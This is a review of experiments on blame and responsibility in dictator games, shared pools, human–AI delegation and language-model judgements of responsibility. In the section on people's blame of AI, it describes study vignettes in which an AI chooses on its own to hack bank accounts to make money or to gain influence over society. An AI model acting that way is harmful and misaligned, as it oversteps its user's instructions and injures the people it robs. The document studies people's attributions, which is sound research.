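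How much Player 2 gave depended more on the result of the roll than on which die Player 1 chose. Player 2 gave $4.29 less after a selfish result than after a fair one, whichever die Player 1 had rolled. Choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost Player 1 another $1.47. Player 2 therefore gave $5.76 less after a selfish result from the selfish die than after a fair result from the fair die, and about a quarter of that difference reflected Player 1's intention. Player 2 gave $2.54 more after a generous result than after a fair one, but did not give significantly more when Player 1 chose the generous die.

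Eleven of the thirty Player 2s responded only to the result, fourteen responded to both result and intention, and five awarded the full $9 every time. No one responded to intention alone, and even the fourteen who took it into account responded strongly to luck. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, because when the researchers asked Player 2 to guess which die Player 1 would choose, 28 of the 30 justified their guess by that die's most likely result.

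People might subtract money after a selfish result just to even out the payoffs. To measure this, Cushman and colleagues ran a version with 30 new pairs in which Player 1 had to roll a single die that made all three results equally likely. Player 2 still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after a fair one, although Player 1 had made no choice. The researchers attribute the remaining $2.12 of the original $4.29 to control. In their view, people hold others accountable for bad results, intended or not, that those others at least partly controlled. In another version, Player 1 chose the allocation directly, and Player 2 gave $5.77 less after a selfish allocation than after a fair one. This is almost exactly the sum of the three estimates for intention, evening out and control.

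The control effect is hard to explain as a judgement about Player 1's mind. In stories about accidents, a bad outcome can lead people to infer that someone was careless. Here Player 2 already knew which die Player 1 had picked and its odds, so the roll revealed nothing more about Player 1. Cushman and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from ordinary life, where people meet again and teaching someone a lesson can be worthwhile even after an accident, if that person could do something to avoid the next one. The habit can also protect people against those who disguise their intentions. Neither reason applied in a single anonymous game, and the experiment did not test the explanation.

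Engl (2022), in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, describes an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2020) that supports the idea that having had a choice matters in itself. Members of the Norwegian public acted as impartial spectators, who could redistribute earnings between two people after a lottery had given everything to one of them. Spectators accepted more inequality when the two people had first chosen between identical lotteries, even though the choice could not change their chances.

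The dollar figures in the trembling-hand game come from small samples and from responses that cost Player 2 nothing and that the experimenters rarely carried out. Victims who had to pay to respond might ignore accidents and respond only to deliberate selfishness, or might not respond at all. The amount Player 2 could subtract was also limited, because a Player 1 who had received nothing had no money to take away. Cushman and colleagues doubt that this limit mattered much, since no one subtracted the full $5 available after a fair result.

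### Harm with several contributors

A single allocator who chooses an unfair split plainly caused it, but when several people contribute to an outcome, observers also have to decide how much each person's choice mattered. Engl proposes a measure of this and tests whether people's ratings follow it. He starts from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. The more choices by others that would have to change to make a person's own choice decisive, the lower that person's responsibility. Engl calls this ex post responsibility because it depends on what everyone actually did. Ex ante responsibility is the value an observer would have expected when the person first had to choose. Overall responsibility is a weighted average of the two, and the weights may differ between observers.

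Suppose A and B each press one of two buttons, and an event happens only if they press the same one. A presses the left button, B has a 90% chance of pressing it too, and the event happens. Either could have prevented it, so A's ex post responsibility is 1, while A's ex ante responsibility is 0.9. Weighting the two equally gives A an overall responsibility of 0.95. If B had a 10% chance of pressing the left button and still pressed it, A's overall responsibility would be 0.55.

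Engl gave 99 people in Cologne pairs of abstract scenarios like this one and asked how responsible A was for the event. All of them saw the first pair below, 60 saw the second, and 39 saw the last two. The figures are the percentages who answered "very", the highest of four options.

| Version with higher predicted responsibility | "Very" | Version with lower predicted responsibility | "Very" |
|---|---|---|---|
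| The event required both A's and B's choices | 58 | Either choice was enough | 35 |
| B was 90% likely to match A's choice | 88 | B was 10% likely to match A's choice | 27 |
| A passed the decision to B, and B caused an event that needed both of them | 26 | A passed the decision to B, and B caused an event that A had declined to cause | 5 |
| A caused the event, and B would probably have prevented it | 87 | A caused the event, and B would probably have caused it anyway | 41 |

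Ratings moved in the predicted direction every time. The first row applies to the shutdown. If A and B had each drawn 8, neither could have kept the service up alone. Engl's results suggest that observers would then hold A less responsible than in the original case, even though A would have drawn more.

But the sizes of the ratings match the formula less well. In the lower version of the third pair, A's choice had made it impossible for A to be decisive, so the measure gives A no responsibility. Only 26% of participants agreed, and more than a third gave A a medium amount or more.

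Engl paid participants €6 if their answer to a randomly selected scenario was the most common answer in their session. This rewards people for predicting a shared opinion, which may differ from their own. The event was just "X", neither good nor bad, so the ratings measure causal responsibility and do not show how much anyone would blame A.

Engl reanalyses evidence about punishment from a voting game by Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015). Three dictators vote in turn on whether to divide money equally with three recipients or take more for themselves. Two votes decide the outcome. The recipients see how each dictator voted and can then pay to punish individual dictators.

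Recipients punished no one more heavily than a third voter who broke a tie in favour of the unequal division. This fits the idea that people look for a decisive choice. However, recipients also punished a first voter who chose the unequal division and was then outvoted by the other two. That voter had caused no loss, and the voter's conduct was nearly neutral by Engl's measure, so the recipients were presumably punishing the attempt. They punished the first voter more when the unequal division went through, so the result mattered here too. Engl finds that his measure still predicts punishment after he controls for several other motives, but it can't fully explain the punishment.

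Allocators can also reduce the punishment they receive by handing over the decision. In an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), which Engl also reanalyses, a dictator could choose between a fair and an unfair division or leave the choice to an intermediary. When the intermediary chose the unfair division, recipients punished the dictator less than they punished dictators who had chosen it themselves. They punished the intermediary about as much as those dictators. Handing the decision to a lottery also reduced the dictator's punishment, even though there was then no other person to blame. In both cases, the dictator could have guaranteed a fair division by choosing it.

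People seem to apply similar reasoning to themselves. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) put participants in groups of eight and offered each member extra money to choose a selfish option. If even one member chose it, eight mice would die or, in another version, a charity would lose €120. This resembles a shared pool that a single overdraw destroys. In Engl's analysis, participants were much more likely to choose the selfish option when they expected more of the others to choose it, with correlations of about 0.65 in both versions.

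Engl takes the steady rise as evidence that people feel less responsible the further they are from being decisive. There are simpler explanations. Participants were unsure what the others would do. Compared with someone who expects one selfish choice, someone who expects three should think it less likely that everybody else will hold back, and so less likely that their own restraint will save the mice. People who had already decided to take the money may also have told themselves that others would do the same.

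People in the same study chose selfishly less often when they decided alone, but this comparison with groups is inconclusive because the harm also differed. A selfish choice killed one mouse when a person decided alone and eight when it was decisive in a group. Engl warns that such comparisons often change the stakes along with the number of people. An experiment on whether people punish groups more leniently than individuals would have the same problem unless it kept both the total harm and each person's gain fixed.

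### What ratings and punishment measure

Ratings can separate one motive from another, but they cost nothing to give, and nobody checks whether they are right. Punishment with real money shows that a person cares enough to act, but not why.

A second dictator game shows how hard it is to infer the reason for a player's choice. In *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia* (Raihani and Bell, 2017), the dictator started with $0.55 and the receiver with $0.05. The dictator could send any amount in five-cent steps. For each possible amount, the receiver then said whether they would pay $0.05 to take $0.15 away from the dictator. The dictator did not learn about this option until after deciding how much to send, so fear of punishment could not have influenced the offer.

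Of 1,544 receivers, 44% would punish at least one amount. The other 56% would not punish even a dictator who sent nothing, though they may still have blamed someone. On average, those who would punish did so when the dictator sent up to about $0.18. Someone who only disliked inequality could make the same choices. If the dictator sends $0.20, the dictator has $0.35 and the receiver $0.25, and punishing leaves them with $0.20 each. Punishing narrows the gap by the same $0.10 when the dictator sends less. The average receiver's choices therefore reveal little about whether the receiver saw the dictator as malicious, greedy or just better off.

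More paranoid participants were more likely to punish, and they punished more generous amounts. Raihani and Bell found that, among participants who had rated dictators' motives in the earlier experiment, those ratings helped to explain the link, although paranoia also had a direct effect. This is the best evidence among these studies that harmful-intent ratings predict behaviour, but it is fairly thin. The analysis was unplanned, and the ratings concerned a different dictator in a different game weeks earlier, so they measured a participant's tendency to see harm rather than their judgement of the person being punished.

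The price of punishing matters too. Participants also played an ultimatum game, in which a receiver can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Paranoia did not predict whether they rejected any offers. Rejecting an offer of more than five cents costs more than punishing the dictator did, and Raihani and Bell suggest that this may explain the difference between the games. Researchers who use punishment to measure blame therefore need to vary its cost and include a condition, as Cushman and colleagues did, in which chance alone sets the allocation, so that they don't count a wish for equal payoffs as blame.

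Victims and observers seem to judge a dictator's motives similarly. In their first experiment, Raihani and Bell predicted that highly paranoid people would see more harmful intent as receivers than as observers, but they found no difference between the roles, for paranoid participants or for anyone else. The loss of 25 cents may have been too small to make people defensive. The result also covers only what people thought the dictator wanted. A victim and an observer could agree about that and still disagree about how much the dictator deserves to lose. The trembling-hand and voting games did not test this, because only the victims could respond.

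### From a split to a shared pool

The receiver in a dictator game makes no decisions and so shares no blame for the outcome, whereas B in the shutdown both lost the service and helped bring it down. Wanting to avoid self-blame therefore gives B a reason to blame A that the receiver lacks. A self-serving bias (claiming more credit for shared successes than blame for shared failures) cannot appear in a dictator game, where one player makes every decision, or in Engl's scenarios, where outsiders rate A and B.

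A dictator also gains exactly what the receiver loses, so greed and spite lead to the same choice. Observers can judge the motive only from their general view of people, which may be why paranoia has such a clear effect. A shared pool can separate the two motives. If A draws so much that the service goes down for everyone, A loses as well, and a greedy A who understood the limit would have stopped short of it. But A may also have misjudged the limit or what the others would take, an explanation that the dictator game excludes.

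Hine and Gifford's participants shared a pool but did not rate whether anyone wished to harm the others. In the trembling-hand game, the result depends partly on chance, but there is only one allocator, and the recipient can see which die that allocator picked. None of these experiments combines a shared pool with noise that hides whether an overdraw was deliberate, so none directly measures how people judge intent in that situation.

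Researchers could build such an experiment from existing methods. Each player could choose an intended harvest, and a die could then raise or lower it before the others saw the amount. The researchers would know what the player had meant to take and could pay the others for guessing it correctly. This would measure how well people tell a deliberate overdraw from an accident, but not whether they can recognise malice, because a player who chose to take too much may only have wanted more. To test whether people recognise malice, the game would need an option that damages the pool and earns the player nothing.

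## How people blame software agents

When a software agent harms someone, an observer can blame the program, the person using it or the company that built it. Blame toward the program is hard to measure with real money, because a program has no money of its own to lose. Most experimenters have therefore measured how much blame a person still receives after sharing a decision with a program, handing a decision over to it or following its advice.

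### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, tested whether people feel less responsible for a selfish choice when they share it with a computer. They ran three versions of a dictator game with 399 people in Jena, most of them students. In the first, one dictator could take €12 and leave the recipient €2, or choose €10 for each of them. In the second, two dictators chose at the same time. If both chose the unequal split, they got €12 each and the recipient got €2, but if either refused, each of the three got €10. In the third, a computer made the second dictator's choice.

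The last two versions were otherwise as similar as possible. The computer chose selfishly as often as human dictators had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. Another participant, who had no say in the computer's choice, received the second dictator's money. A dictator who wanted a partner to earn more therefore had the same reason to be selfish in both versions.

Before learning the outcome, dictators rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they would be if the unequal split went through. Those who shared the choice with another person felt 14 points less responsible than those who chose alone. Those who shared it with a computer felt only 2 points less responsible than those who shared it with a person, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points lower to 4 points higher. Guilt differed by about 1 point between these two groups, with an interval from 10 points lower to 12 points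 higher, and the proportion of selfish choices did not differ reliably. Because each version had only about 61 active dictators and the intervals are wide, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The formal measures of causal responsibility fit this result fairly well. Either dictator could have prevented the unequal split, just as A or B could have prevented the shutdown. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is therefore 1 for each dictator, the same as for a dictator who chooses alone. Engl's ex ante responsibility is lower for a dictator with a partner, because the partner might have refused the unequal split anyway. The computer was as likely to refuse as a person, so Engl's measure predicts no difference between the two kinds of partner.

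But the dictators did judge the partners themselves differently. They held the computer 15 points less responsible than other dictators held a human partner, and recipients also held it less responsible. The computer's causal contribution was the same as the human's, so people must have been rating something more than cause. Dictators did not hold themselves more responsible when their partner was a computer, although Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected them to. Each dictator rated the two players on separate sliders, so a lower rating for the computer did not require a higher one for anyone else.

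Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an earlier study by Moon and Nass (1998) in which people who felt unlike a computer tended to blame it for failures and take the credit for successes. People who felt similar to it did the opposite. So an egocentric bias towards a software partner may depend on how people see that partner.

### Delegating to a machine and taking its advice

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) let the people affected by a decision reward or punish whoever made it, whereas the dictators in Jena rated their own responsibility. The 149 participants each solved ten picture puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count for someone else, who earned a bonus if one randomly chosen answer was correct. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and, for the other 73, an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the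 people in the room.

Participants could add up to €4 to the pay of the person whose decision affected them, or deduct up to €4 from it, at no cost to themselves. They said what they would do in each possible case before learning what had happened. The table gives the average adjustments in experimental units, with ten units worth €1.

| Possible delegate | Result | Used own answers | Delegated |
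|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Correct | +20.3 | +20.9 |
| Another person | Wrong | +7.3 | +8.3 |
| Algorithm | Correct | +23.8 | +27.0 |
| Algorithm | Wrong | +8.5 | +13.0 |

After a wrong answer, participants still rewarded people on average, but they gave 4.4 units more to those who had delegated to the algorithm than to those who had made the mistake themselves. With a human delegate, the gap was only 1 unit. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine can help people avoid punishment.

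The evidence for this is weak. The gap of 4.4 units is only just significant (p = 0.041), and the researchers do not report a test of whether it is larger than the gap of 1 unit. Participants also gave 3.2 units more for delegating to the algorithm when the answer was correct. That difference was not significant, but it is nearly as large as the 4.4-unit gap, so participants may just have approved of using the algorithm whatever the result. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, also described by Kirchkamp and Strobel, observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to a computer, regardless of the outcome.

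Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied people who take advice but still make the decision themselves, using a larger sample and costly punishment. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written either by a person or by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators, representative of the US population, learned what the advice recommended, whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it, and what the decision-maker chose. They could punish the decision-maker by spending up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took 3 from the decision-maker.

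Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. This took about 16 points from the decision-maker, or two fifths of what they had gained by being selfish. Evaluators spent less if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, 4.35 points when a person had written it and 4.33 when GPT-4 had. They spent more if the decision-maker had ignored generous advice, 6.21 points when a person had written it and 6.03 when GPT-4 had. Whether the advice came from a person or GPT-4 made little difference, since the confidence intervals exclude any difference larger than about half a point.

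Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible. When a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for GPT-4. Evaluators therefore assigned slightly less responsibility to the AI than to the human adviser, but they did not punish people more for following the AI's advice. Leib and colleagues treat the ratings as exploratory and suggest that a gap of 2 points may be too small to affect what people will pay for. The rating and the punishment may also have directed attention differently, since the rating required evaluators to think about the adviser but they could punish only the decision-maker.

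These experiments give little reason to think that involving a machine protects a person from blame better than involving another person does. Bad advice reduced punishment a little, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Delegating to a machine might reduce it more, because the machine then makes the decision, but the experiment that suggests this is small.

### Punishing the program itself

Merz and Terrucha, in *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, come closer to measuring blame of the program itself. They used the trembling-hand game with human and AI decision-makers, and varied whether the intention was good or bad and whether the outcome was fair or unfair. Their preliminary results resemble those of the original game, in which people responded more to the outcome of the roll than to the die the allocator had chosen. Punishment depended mainly on outcomes,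 and intentions had only a marginal effect for human decision-makers. When the outcome was unintended, punishment did not differ significantly between humans and AI. Their conference abstract gives no sample size or figures, so readers cannot tell how large any difference was.

If this result holds up, it will need an explanation. Cushman and colleagues suggested that people punish accidents partly because punishment can teach someone to be more careful. That reason makes little sense for a program that cannot learn from a fine. People might punish it anyway out of habit or to even out the payoffs. A chance-only condition like the one in the original experiment would help distinguish these explanations.

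Experimenters also have to decide who loses money when participants punish a program. Leib and colleagues cite evidence that how people treat a machine depends on how its payoffs work, which is one reason they did not let evaluators punish the advisers. Outside the laboratory, people may redirect punishment when they lack a suitable target. Feier and colleagues discuss what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but the machine that caused it is not an appropriate target. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

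### Worse treatment is not always blame

People also treat software partners worse than human ones even when the partner has done nothing wrong. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money. In some cases ChatGPT decided for the other player, who still received the payoff. Most participants made one choice for when the other player decided and another for when ChatGPT did.

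| Decision | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt, where cooperating pays best if both do it | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer out of 10 in an ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

These differences can't be a response to ChatGPT's behaviour, because participants got no feedback between games. In fact, ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Blame for handing the decision over probably doesn't explain the differences either. Participants also behaved worse towards ChatGPT when it had taken over at random, and an index of prosocial behaviour was about the same whether the other player had delegated or not (0.53 and 0.55). Participants seem either to have acted on what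 they expected of ChatGPT or to have cared less about fairness when it was involved. They also made the two decisions side by side, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference.

The closest thing to punishment in these games was rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game. Participants demanded at least 4.17 units from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a human, a difference too small to matter much. They believed less in ChatGPT's kindness than in a human's (0.61 against 0.66) and rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative. But Dvorak and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought their partner intended harm. Someone can expect unkindness from a partner they think is selfish or does not understand the game, without thinking that it wants to hurt them.

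Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied a setting closer to a shared resource. Groups of three had to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all 2,234 players were human, and none of them knew their own label.

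In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled human. Part of the gap arose because players labelled AI were in fewer final agreements (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but about 71% of it came from receiving less when they were included. Human players who faced one opponent of each kind initially offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. The gap in earnings was similar whether the AI was described as acting for a person (£0.148 a round) or for itself (£0.160).

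Players may have thought that an AI would accept less, that it did not deserve an equal share, or that it would bargain unfairly. Godazgar and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate strategic expectations from judgements of moral standing, and their main analyses include no rating of the opponents' motives. The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds, although it should have grown if players were increasingly blaming AI opponents for what they did. This fits a fixed expectation about AI better than growing resentment, but players could also have blamed AI opponents from the first round and to the same degree throughout.

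The deception meant that people made every decision, so differences between human and AI behaviour cannot explain the gap. But players were responding only to a label, and a real software agent might bargain in a way that changed their opinion of it. Participants also had to believe the label, and about 9% said afterwards that they had doubted it. Dvorak and colleagues used real ChatGPT decisions, but participants did not see those decisions while playing, so they too were judging their idea of the system rather than its behaviour.

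In the shutdown case, generally worse treatment of programs could easily be mistaken for blame. Suppose C learns that A is a program and leaves it only 1 unit the next day. C may blame A for the shutdown, but C might have left any program that little even before the shutdown. To measure blame, researchers would need to compare how C treated A before and after the shutdown.

### The same act by a person and by a program

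Researchers can use written cases to ask directly about blame, but the results appear to conflict. Godazgar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues (2026), which found that people behave less prosocially towards software partners than towards human partners, and also hold the software less responsible. But in the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants blamed an AI much more than the person using it.

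In that experiment, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The AI decides to do so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. They also rated the AI higher than the user on how much it caused the losses (80 against 42) and how well it could foresee them (68 against 38).

These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The meta-analysis tested whether people hold a program less responsible than a person in the same position, while the experiment compared an AI that chose a crime with a user who only asked for money. In later experiments in the same study, the researchers swapped the roles of the person and the AI in the stories, which makes both comparisons possible.

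| What the agent did | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other agent to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts because the other agent said to | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other agent only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make money | 94 | 74 |

In every row, people blamed a person more than an AI for the same act. But they still blamed an AI that chose to hack more than a user who asked only for money. Being an AI therefore reduced blame by less than the difference in blame between committing a crime and setting a harmless goal.

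Each row compares two separately recruited samples, and the second was older on average. The gaps of 20 to 40 points are probably too large for these sampling differences to explain. But the stories may not have been equally believable, since a person who hacks a bank because an AI said to is stranger than an AI that follows a user's order.

Stuart and Kneer (2021) also compared how much people blamed different agents for the same decision in a story about farming. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants blamed a robot less than they blamed a person or a corporation.

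People do not always blame machines less than humans. The same review of earlier work mentions an experiment by Malle and colleagues (2015) on moral dilemmas, in which people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to make the choice with the best overall result. In studies of self-driving cars, people have also blamed the system more than they blamed human drivers. People may hold machines to different standards, which would lead them to blame a machine less for some acts and more for others.

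Blame also depends on how much the AI decides for itself. When the user ordered the hack, which the researchers treat as misuse, participants blamed the user far more than the AI (87 against 47). When the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more than the user (74 against 50). Whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference. In one story, an AI sought money to gain influence over society, and participants gave it 73 and the user 49.

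When the user orders the hack, participants hold the user more responsible than the AI, whereas observers judging two people tend to hold whoever carries out the crime more responsible. The researchers suggest that people expect a human accomplice to be able to refuse, so they take compliance as a sign that the accomplice shares the criminal aim. People may think an AI that obeys had less choice. Participants also thought the AI was less able to foresee the losses when it followed an order than when it chose the method itself (52 against 69), although it made the same transfers in both stories.

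These results suggest that if A in the shutdown were a program whose user had told it to draw 6 units despite the limit, people would mostly blame the user. If the user had only asked it to finish a job and it had chosen to draw 6, people would blame A more, though less than they would blame a person who did the same.

### Users and developers as targets of blame

Adding a developer to the bank story changed how people judged the user more than how they judged the AI. In one version, the developer found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not run the tests. Participants rated the developer similarly in both versions and gave it a large causal role in each.

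When the user had ordered the hack, participants still blamed the user more than the developer. They thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm, presumably because it knew what the system could do. When the user had asked only for money, mentioning the developer's failure clearly lowered ratings of the user, even though in the new story, unlike the original, the user also left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed in either version.

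The researchers infer that adding a human actor affects only how people judge other humans, but in their last experiment, adding another piece of software also made the user look less blameworthy. The scenario had no developer and split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the illegal method, the split lowered the user's average blame from 50 to 28, while the language model got 70 and the tool 79. The split may have lowered the user's blame by spreading responsibility over more agents, or just by describing in more detail how much the software had done.

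How a company describes its system after an accident could therefore affect how much people blame the user. The total amount of blame could vary, however, because participants rated each agent on a separate scale and could rate everyone high or everyone low. Leib and colleagues instead had evaluators divide responsibility on a single scale, so blaming the adviser more meant blaming the decision-maker less. Results from the two kinds of question are not directly comparable.

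People sometimes blame humans less when an AI is involved, but not always. Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people found less fault with humans who monitored an AI than with humans who worked without one. They also discuss Elish's concern that human operators will become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for accidents they had little power to prevent. The bank stories suggest that blame depends on what the person did. Participants heavily blamed a user who ordered the crime, even when the AI carried it out alone.

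In all the bank stories the harm was hypothetical, and nobody gained or lost money by blaming one agent instead of another. The stories also stated what the AI had decided to do, so they show how much people blame an AI when told that it chose a harmful act, but not whether people would infer that choice from its behaviour. In the paid experiments, participants judged real decisions but could punish only one party, so nobody had to divide a real penalty between a program's user and its developer, as people would often have to do after an accident with a shared system.

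## How language models judge written cases

Researchers can give a language model a written case that people have already judged and compare the answers. Even if the answers match, the model may have reached them differently, so several teams have written cases in which different ways of judging lead to different verdicts.

### Judging by force or by effort

*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength between 1 and 10, the most force they can produce, and an effort, the percentage of that strength they use. A contestant with a strength of 5 and an effort of 60% produces a force of 3. The pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight. In each of the 55 cases, the two contestants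 have the same strength, the same effort or the same force.

The researchers gave text descriptions of the cases to three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4). They asked how much blame each contestant deserved for a failure, or how much credit for a success, from 0 to 10. In a second experiment, they asked how large a bonus to give each contestant, also from 0 to 10. Each prompt asked about one contestant, and the researchers repeated each prompt with the contestants in the opposite order. They averaged the possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so a 40% chance of "5" and a 60% chance of "10" counted as 8.

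They then compared the answers with people's judgements from earlier studies and with seven simple rules, which they call cognitive models. After a failure, the rules assign blame as follows:

- Force: a contestant who produced less force gets more blame.
- Strength: a stronger contestant gets more blame.
- Effort: a contestant who tried less gets more blame.
- Own alternatives: a contestant gets more blame if extra effort from them would probably have lifted the box.
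- Partner's alternatives: a contestant gets less blame if extra effort from the partner would probably have lifted it.
- Both contestants' alternatives: the average of the previous two rules.
- Ensemble: the average of the effort rule and the rule for both contestants' alternatives.

Suppose the box weighs 5. Contestant 1 has a strength of 4 and an effort of 50%, and contestant 2 has a strength of 8 and an effort of 25%. Each produces a force of 2, so they fall one unit short. Contestant 1 needed an effort of at least 75% to supply the missing unit. Under the rules, every higher level of effort, in steps of one percentage point, is equally likely. Of the 50 levels above 50%, 26 are high enough, so contestant 1 had a 0.52 chance of changing the result. Contestant 2 needed at least 38%, and 63 of the 75 levels above 25% are high enough, so contestant 2 had a 0.84 chance.

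The table shows each rule's blame, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, for this case and for a case from the study. In the study's case, the box also weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5, but contestant 1 uses 20% of that strength and contestant 2 uses 60%.

| Rule | Equal force: contestant 1 | Equal force: contestant 2 | Equal strength: contestant 1 | Equal strength: contestant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
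| Force | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Strength | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Effort | 5 | 7.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Own alternatives | 5.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Partner's alternatives | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Both contestants' alternatives | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Ensemble | 4.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

Most of the rules give the same result in the equal-strength case, where contestant 1 tried less and lifted less. The force rule assigns equal blame to the two contestants in the equal-force case, while all the others assign more to contestant 2, who was stronger and tried less.

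The three language models also gave contestants of equal force about equal blame, whereas people blamed the stronger one, who had tried less. When the contestants had tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, but the models put more blame on the weaker one. The force rule best fits the models' pattern of blame. It also best predicted their bonuses, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.95. The effort rule predicted people's bonuses almost perfectly (0.97 and 0.98), and the ensemble rule best predicted their blame and credit (0.92 and 0.90).

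The credit that models gave for successes correlated strongly with the credit people gave, between 0.79 and 0.90. For blame after failures, the correlations were −0.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for GPT-4. *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), by the same team, extended the comparison to ten models by adding an older OpenAI model, four Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The table gives the correlation of each model's answers with the force rule and with the ensemble rule, which best describes people's answers.

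| Model | Failures: force | Failures: ensemble | Successes: force | Successes: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
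| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

After successes, the two rules predict most models' answers about equally well. A model that counts only force would still agree with people about credit most of the time, so such agreement is weak evidence that a model judges as people do. The main evidence for the force rule comes from failures, where it predicts the answers of seven of the ten models much better than the ensemble rule does.

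GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B gave more blame to contestants who had produced more force. They also gave those contestants more credit after successes, so the models may have been rating the size of the contribution whether the question asked about blame or credit. Among models from the same company, larger ones tended to agree more with people about failures. All ten models came out in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more closely with people.

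Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have become a success than the reverse. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts gave each contestant's effort as a number, so a model could have judged by effort without imagining any alternative. The researchers also suggest that people value effort as a sign of willingness to cooperate, and that models trained on internet text may not have learned to do the same. They propose telling a model that the contestants will work together again, to see whether it gives effort more weight.

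If models judge shared-resource cases the same way, they would base blame on how much each agent drew and ignore how easily it could have drawn less. Suppose A and B each draw 5 units and the service shuts down, but A's job could have waited and B's could not. People would probably blame A more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also assigns A more blame, because it includes how much an agent would have had to give up to act otherwise. A model that judged by quantity alone would blame them equally. However, the contestants in the box-lifting studies failed by doing too little, while A and B did too much, and the studies did not test whether models judge both kinds of failure the same way.

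### The same failure from two roles

In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to blame one's own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on their personal faults. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this asymmetry in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, using their Ambiguous Failure Benchmark. The benchmark has 200 short records of failed work. In half, a person gives an agent a task, and in the other half, one software agent plans the work and another carries it out.

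The records have no right answer. In one, an agent asks another to "clean up" a file of code. The second agent deletes 12 lines of unused imports and functions and reports that it has finished. This is not what the first agent wanted, but the cause could be the vague request or the second agent's failure to ask for clarification.

Each model judged every record twice, once with a prompt describing the work as its own and once with a prompt describing it as another agent's. Both times, the model had to choose between an internal cause (a fault in the agent that did the work) and an external one, such as vague instructions.

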